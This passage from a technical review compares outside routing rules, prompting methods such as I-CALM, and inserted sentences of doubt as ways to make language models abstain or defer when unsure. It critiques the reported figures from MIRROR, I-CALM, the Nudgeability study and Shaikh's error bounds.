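The benefit is much smaller with a more realistic helper. On a sample of 540 escalated parts, people and tools were right only 50.2% of the time. With a helper that is right half the time, routing raised success from 37.3% to 47.5%. Handing over the same number of parts at random would have raised it to about 43.6%, because the helper was better than the average model, so choosing by area added only about four points. Handing over everything would have raised success to 50%, more than routing did.

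The router left the models the questions in their strongest areas, but they answered only about 45% of those correctly. If accuracy were all that mattered, those questions should have gone to the helper too, so keeping them makes sense only if the helper is expensive. The benchmark's cost model puts the extra cost of routing at 0.28%, which is hard to believe when the router sends half the work elsewhere, much of it to people.

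The size of the fall in confident failures is also uncertain, because the published figures differ. The headline reduction is 76%, but it is 62% in a summary table and 53% in a sensitivity analysis that uses the main definition of a weak area. The reduction was about 60% in each of the two task formats that included outside routing. The baseline seems to include a third format, without tools, in which failures were more common, and this may explain part of the larger headline figure. The highest baseline failure rate is 0.937 in the text, but DeepSeek V3 has a rate of 1.000 in the main table.

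A secondary measure, the knowing-doing index, was negative for 13 of the 16 models, which the paper interprets as a sign that they know better than they act. The formula is

$$\text{index} = \text{gap} - (1 - \text{confident failure rate}),$$

so fewer failures make the index more negative. With equal gaps, a model that never failed confidently would appear to have a worse knowing-doing problem than one that always did. The gap in the formula doesn't measure self-knowledge either. It is the difference in a model's accuracy between a prompt that asks it to bet on its answer and one that doesn't.

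Wang accepts that fine-tuning might close the gap where prompting fails, but calls this an open question. MIRROR includes no models trained to act on their uncertainty, so it compares outside routing with prompting but not with training.

### Stating the payoffs in a prompt

I-CALM, a prompting method from Zong and colleagues, combines a request for a confidence figure with each answer, a stated payoff for each outcome, and five principles, such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". In the main test, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 70%.

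The researchers compared I-CALM with an outside rule that withholds the answers with the lowest stated confidence, and set the rule to give the same number of answers as I-CALM. The questions came from PopQA, a factual benchmark with many obscure subjects. Abstention quality is, as before, the share of wrong guesses withheld minus the share of right guesses withheld.

| Model | Questions answered | Wrong when answering, outside rule | Wrong when answering, I-CALM | Abstention quality, outside rule | Abstention quality, I-CALM |
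|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

I-CALM did better on two of the three models, so taking the decision away from the model does not always help. A model that decides for itself may use information that its stated confidence leaves out. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% in abstention quality over the best matched alternative, but this averages a 78% gain for Llama, a 16% gain for Gemini and an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini.

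Compared with a plain request for an answer, I-CALM reduced each model's right answers by 8 or 9 per hundred questions and its wrong answers by 22 to 43. That is a good trade unless wrong answers do little harm. Under the announced scoring, however, every model would have done better by refusing every question. A refusal earns 0.40 points, while GPT-5 mini averaged about 0.34 points per question, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21.

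Removing any part of the prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's abstention quality, which was 0.44 with the full prompt. Without the payoffs, the quality fell to 0.33, and the model answered 76% of the questions instead of 56%. Without the request for confidence, the quality fell to 0.30, and the model answered only 25%. Asking for a confidence figure therefore made the model answer more questions and made it better at choosing which answers to withhold. Removing the principles had a smaller effect, lowering the quality to 0.38.

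The models don't seem to calculate with the payoffs. When the researchers raised the penalty for a mistake from 1 point to 100, the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong hardly changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 lowered that share to 28.5%. But the model still answered about two-thirds of the questions it would have got right, even though abstaining now earned 40 times as many points as a right answer.

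The announced payoffs therefore work more like a hint about how careful to be. A developer can find a wording that gives a useful balance for one model, but can't assume changing the stated penalty will move the model's threshold by the right amount. An outside rule avoids this problem because its threshold follows directly from the payoffs.

### A sentence of doubt

Another way to intervene in a reasoning model is to have a program add text to its written reasoning before it decides. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) tested the effect of text expressing confidence or doubt.

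Researchers gave nine open-weight models questions that the models could answer directly or pass to a search or retrieval tool. They saved each model's reasoning until just before it decided whether to use the tool. They then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" and let the model continue. Everything before the added sentence was identical, so the difference in tool use measures the effect of changing that sentence.

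In one example, a model had to work out whether Gandhi watched the television show *Bonanza*. It had already recalled that Gandhi died in 1948 and that the show began in 1959. After the sentence expressing doubt, it searched the web for both dates.

Across nine models and two question sets, models used the tool more after a sentence expressing doubt than after one expressing confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, tool use shifted by 53 to 70 points. Models can therefore change their decisions in response to expressed confidence without special training. The same doubt usually had less effect when the sentence attributed it to an expert.

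The researchers then checked whether the model changed its decisions on the right questions. They counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had failed without one, or switched to answering by itself on a question it had got right. A median of 42% of the changes were well targeted. The median improvement over a random choice among the same opportunities was only 2 points. Random choice does not give 50% because a model that gets most questions right has few failures to hand over to the tool.

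That result is weaker evidence about the models' judgement than it may seem, because the researchers added the same sentences to every question. The sentences therefore carried no information about which questions the model would fail. A model that obeyed them completely would change every decision it could, so by construction it would show no improvement over random selection. To score well, a model would have to disregard the sentences whenever they were misleading. The test therefore measures whether a model uses its own judgement to resist a bad signal, and leaves open whether a good signal would help.

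A model that follows such sentences indiscriminately could make good use of an accurate signal. On one question set, Gemma 4 E4B used the tool 13% of the time after a sentence expressing confidence and 80% after one expressing doubt, and these changes in tool use were no better targeted than chance. Suppose a program added doubt to 70% of the questions the model would fail and 30% of those it would get right, and confidence to the rest. If the model responded the same way to both groups, it would use the tool on about 60% of the questions it would fail and 33% of those it would get right. The experiment did not test this, but Saxena and Upadhyay suggest, as a next step, putting real confidence estimates in the same place.

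Such a program would still leave the final choice to the model, so the result would be less predictable than with a fixed rule. Even a neutral sentence, "This is the answer I arrived at", lowered one model's tool use by 31 points on one question set, though it usually had little effect.

Without any added sentence, the models already used the tool somewhat more on questions they would fail. This was true in 17 of 18 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 5.6 points.

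The study's best evidence for having a separate program decide when a model hands over a question comes from a test that replaced the tool with a free expert, which the prompt described as always correct. Models still answered 19 to 96% of the questions themselves, and they had failed 11 to 45% of those when working alone. A program given the expert's price and accuracy would have handed over every question.

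### Trying again instead of abstaining

A program can also use a model's confidence to decide how much effort to spend on a problem. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* adds a control layer, called a harness, around a model without changing its weights. The model assesses its chances of solving a problem before attempting it and judges its answer afterwards. The harness uses both assessments to decide whether to trust the answer, try again, stop, or combine several attempts.

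Another attempt may turn a wrong answer into a right one, which withholding answers can't do. The paper reports that the harness improved the base model on science, coding and image-based reasoning problems without fine-tuning on any particular benchmark. It argues that strong models may already have useful knowledge about themselves but need an explicit mechanism to act on it.

The improvement requires extra computation for the self-assessments and repeated attempts. More attempts can raise accuracy even when they are allotted at random, so the confidence signals account only for gains beyond what the same amount of computation would achieve without them. "Without training" here means without retraining the model, since the harness still needs example data to fit its control rule. The paper leaves long agent tasks to future work.

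### What outside rules and training need

A usable confidence signal is essential for both approaches. Shaikh proves a limit on how much a poor one can cost. With the threshold set correctly, the extra cost per question is at most

$$L \times \text{average error in the confidence estimate}.$$

An estimate that is off by five percentage points on average adds an expected loss of at most 5% of the penalty for a mistake per question. A wrong estimate does harm only when it and the true chance of being right fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If they are both close to the threshold, the two options have nearly the same expected penalty.

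Confident mistakes are the main danger. In a simulation, Shaikh gave a growing share of failures the same signals as successes. When that share reached 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also handed over fewer questions, 37% instead of 47%, because it kept the failures that looked like successes. No threshold can separate these failures from successes, and a model trained to follow the same signal would keep them too.

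An outside rule can use output probabilities, a probe on the activations or a record of past accuracy, even if the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect any of them. On HotpotQA, output probabilities ranked answers about as well as RLCR's trained confidence reports. Correcting the scale of those probabilities requires a sample of marked answers, and probably a new sample when the subject changes. Many commercial services hide activations and probabilities, which may leave stated confidence as the only signal. In that case, training the model to report its confidence more accurately could help the outside rule as much as it helps the model.

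Both approaches also need a penalty for mistakes, which an outside rule takes as a setting. RLEC's trained model adjusted only partly to a stated threshold, and the model trained on worked examples of escalation could apply stated penalties reliably only when the prompt gave an accuracy figure.

The helper's quality matters as much as the model's. Shaikh's simulation assumes that the helper is equally good at every question, which allowed the combined system to reach 96% accuracy with a helper that was right 90% of the time. Shaikh warns against giving that figure any weight, because questions that are hard for a small model are often hard for a larger one too. An operator can measure the helper's accuracy on different kinds of question and update the rule for deferring when the helper changes, whereas a model trained with one helper may keep deferring at the old rate when paired with a new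 one.

An outside rule is less useful when the model has to work out what kind of help it needs. A program can stop a coding agent whose confidence has dropped, but the agent still has to identify the missing fact and ask for it. In the tests of incomplete coding tasks, agents often failed to do this, and training made one of them better at it.
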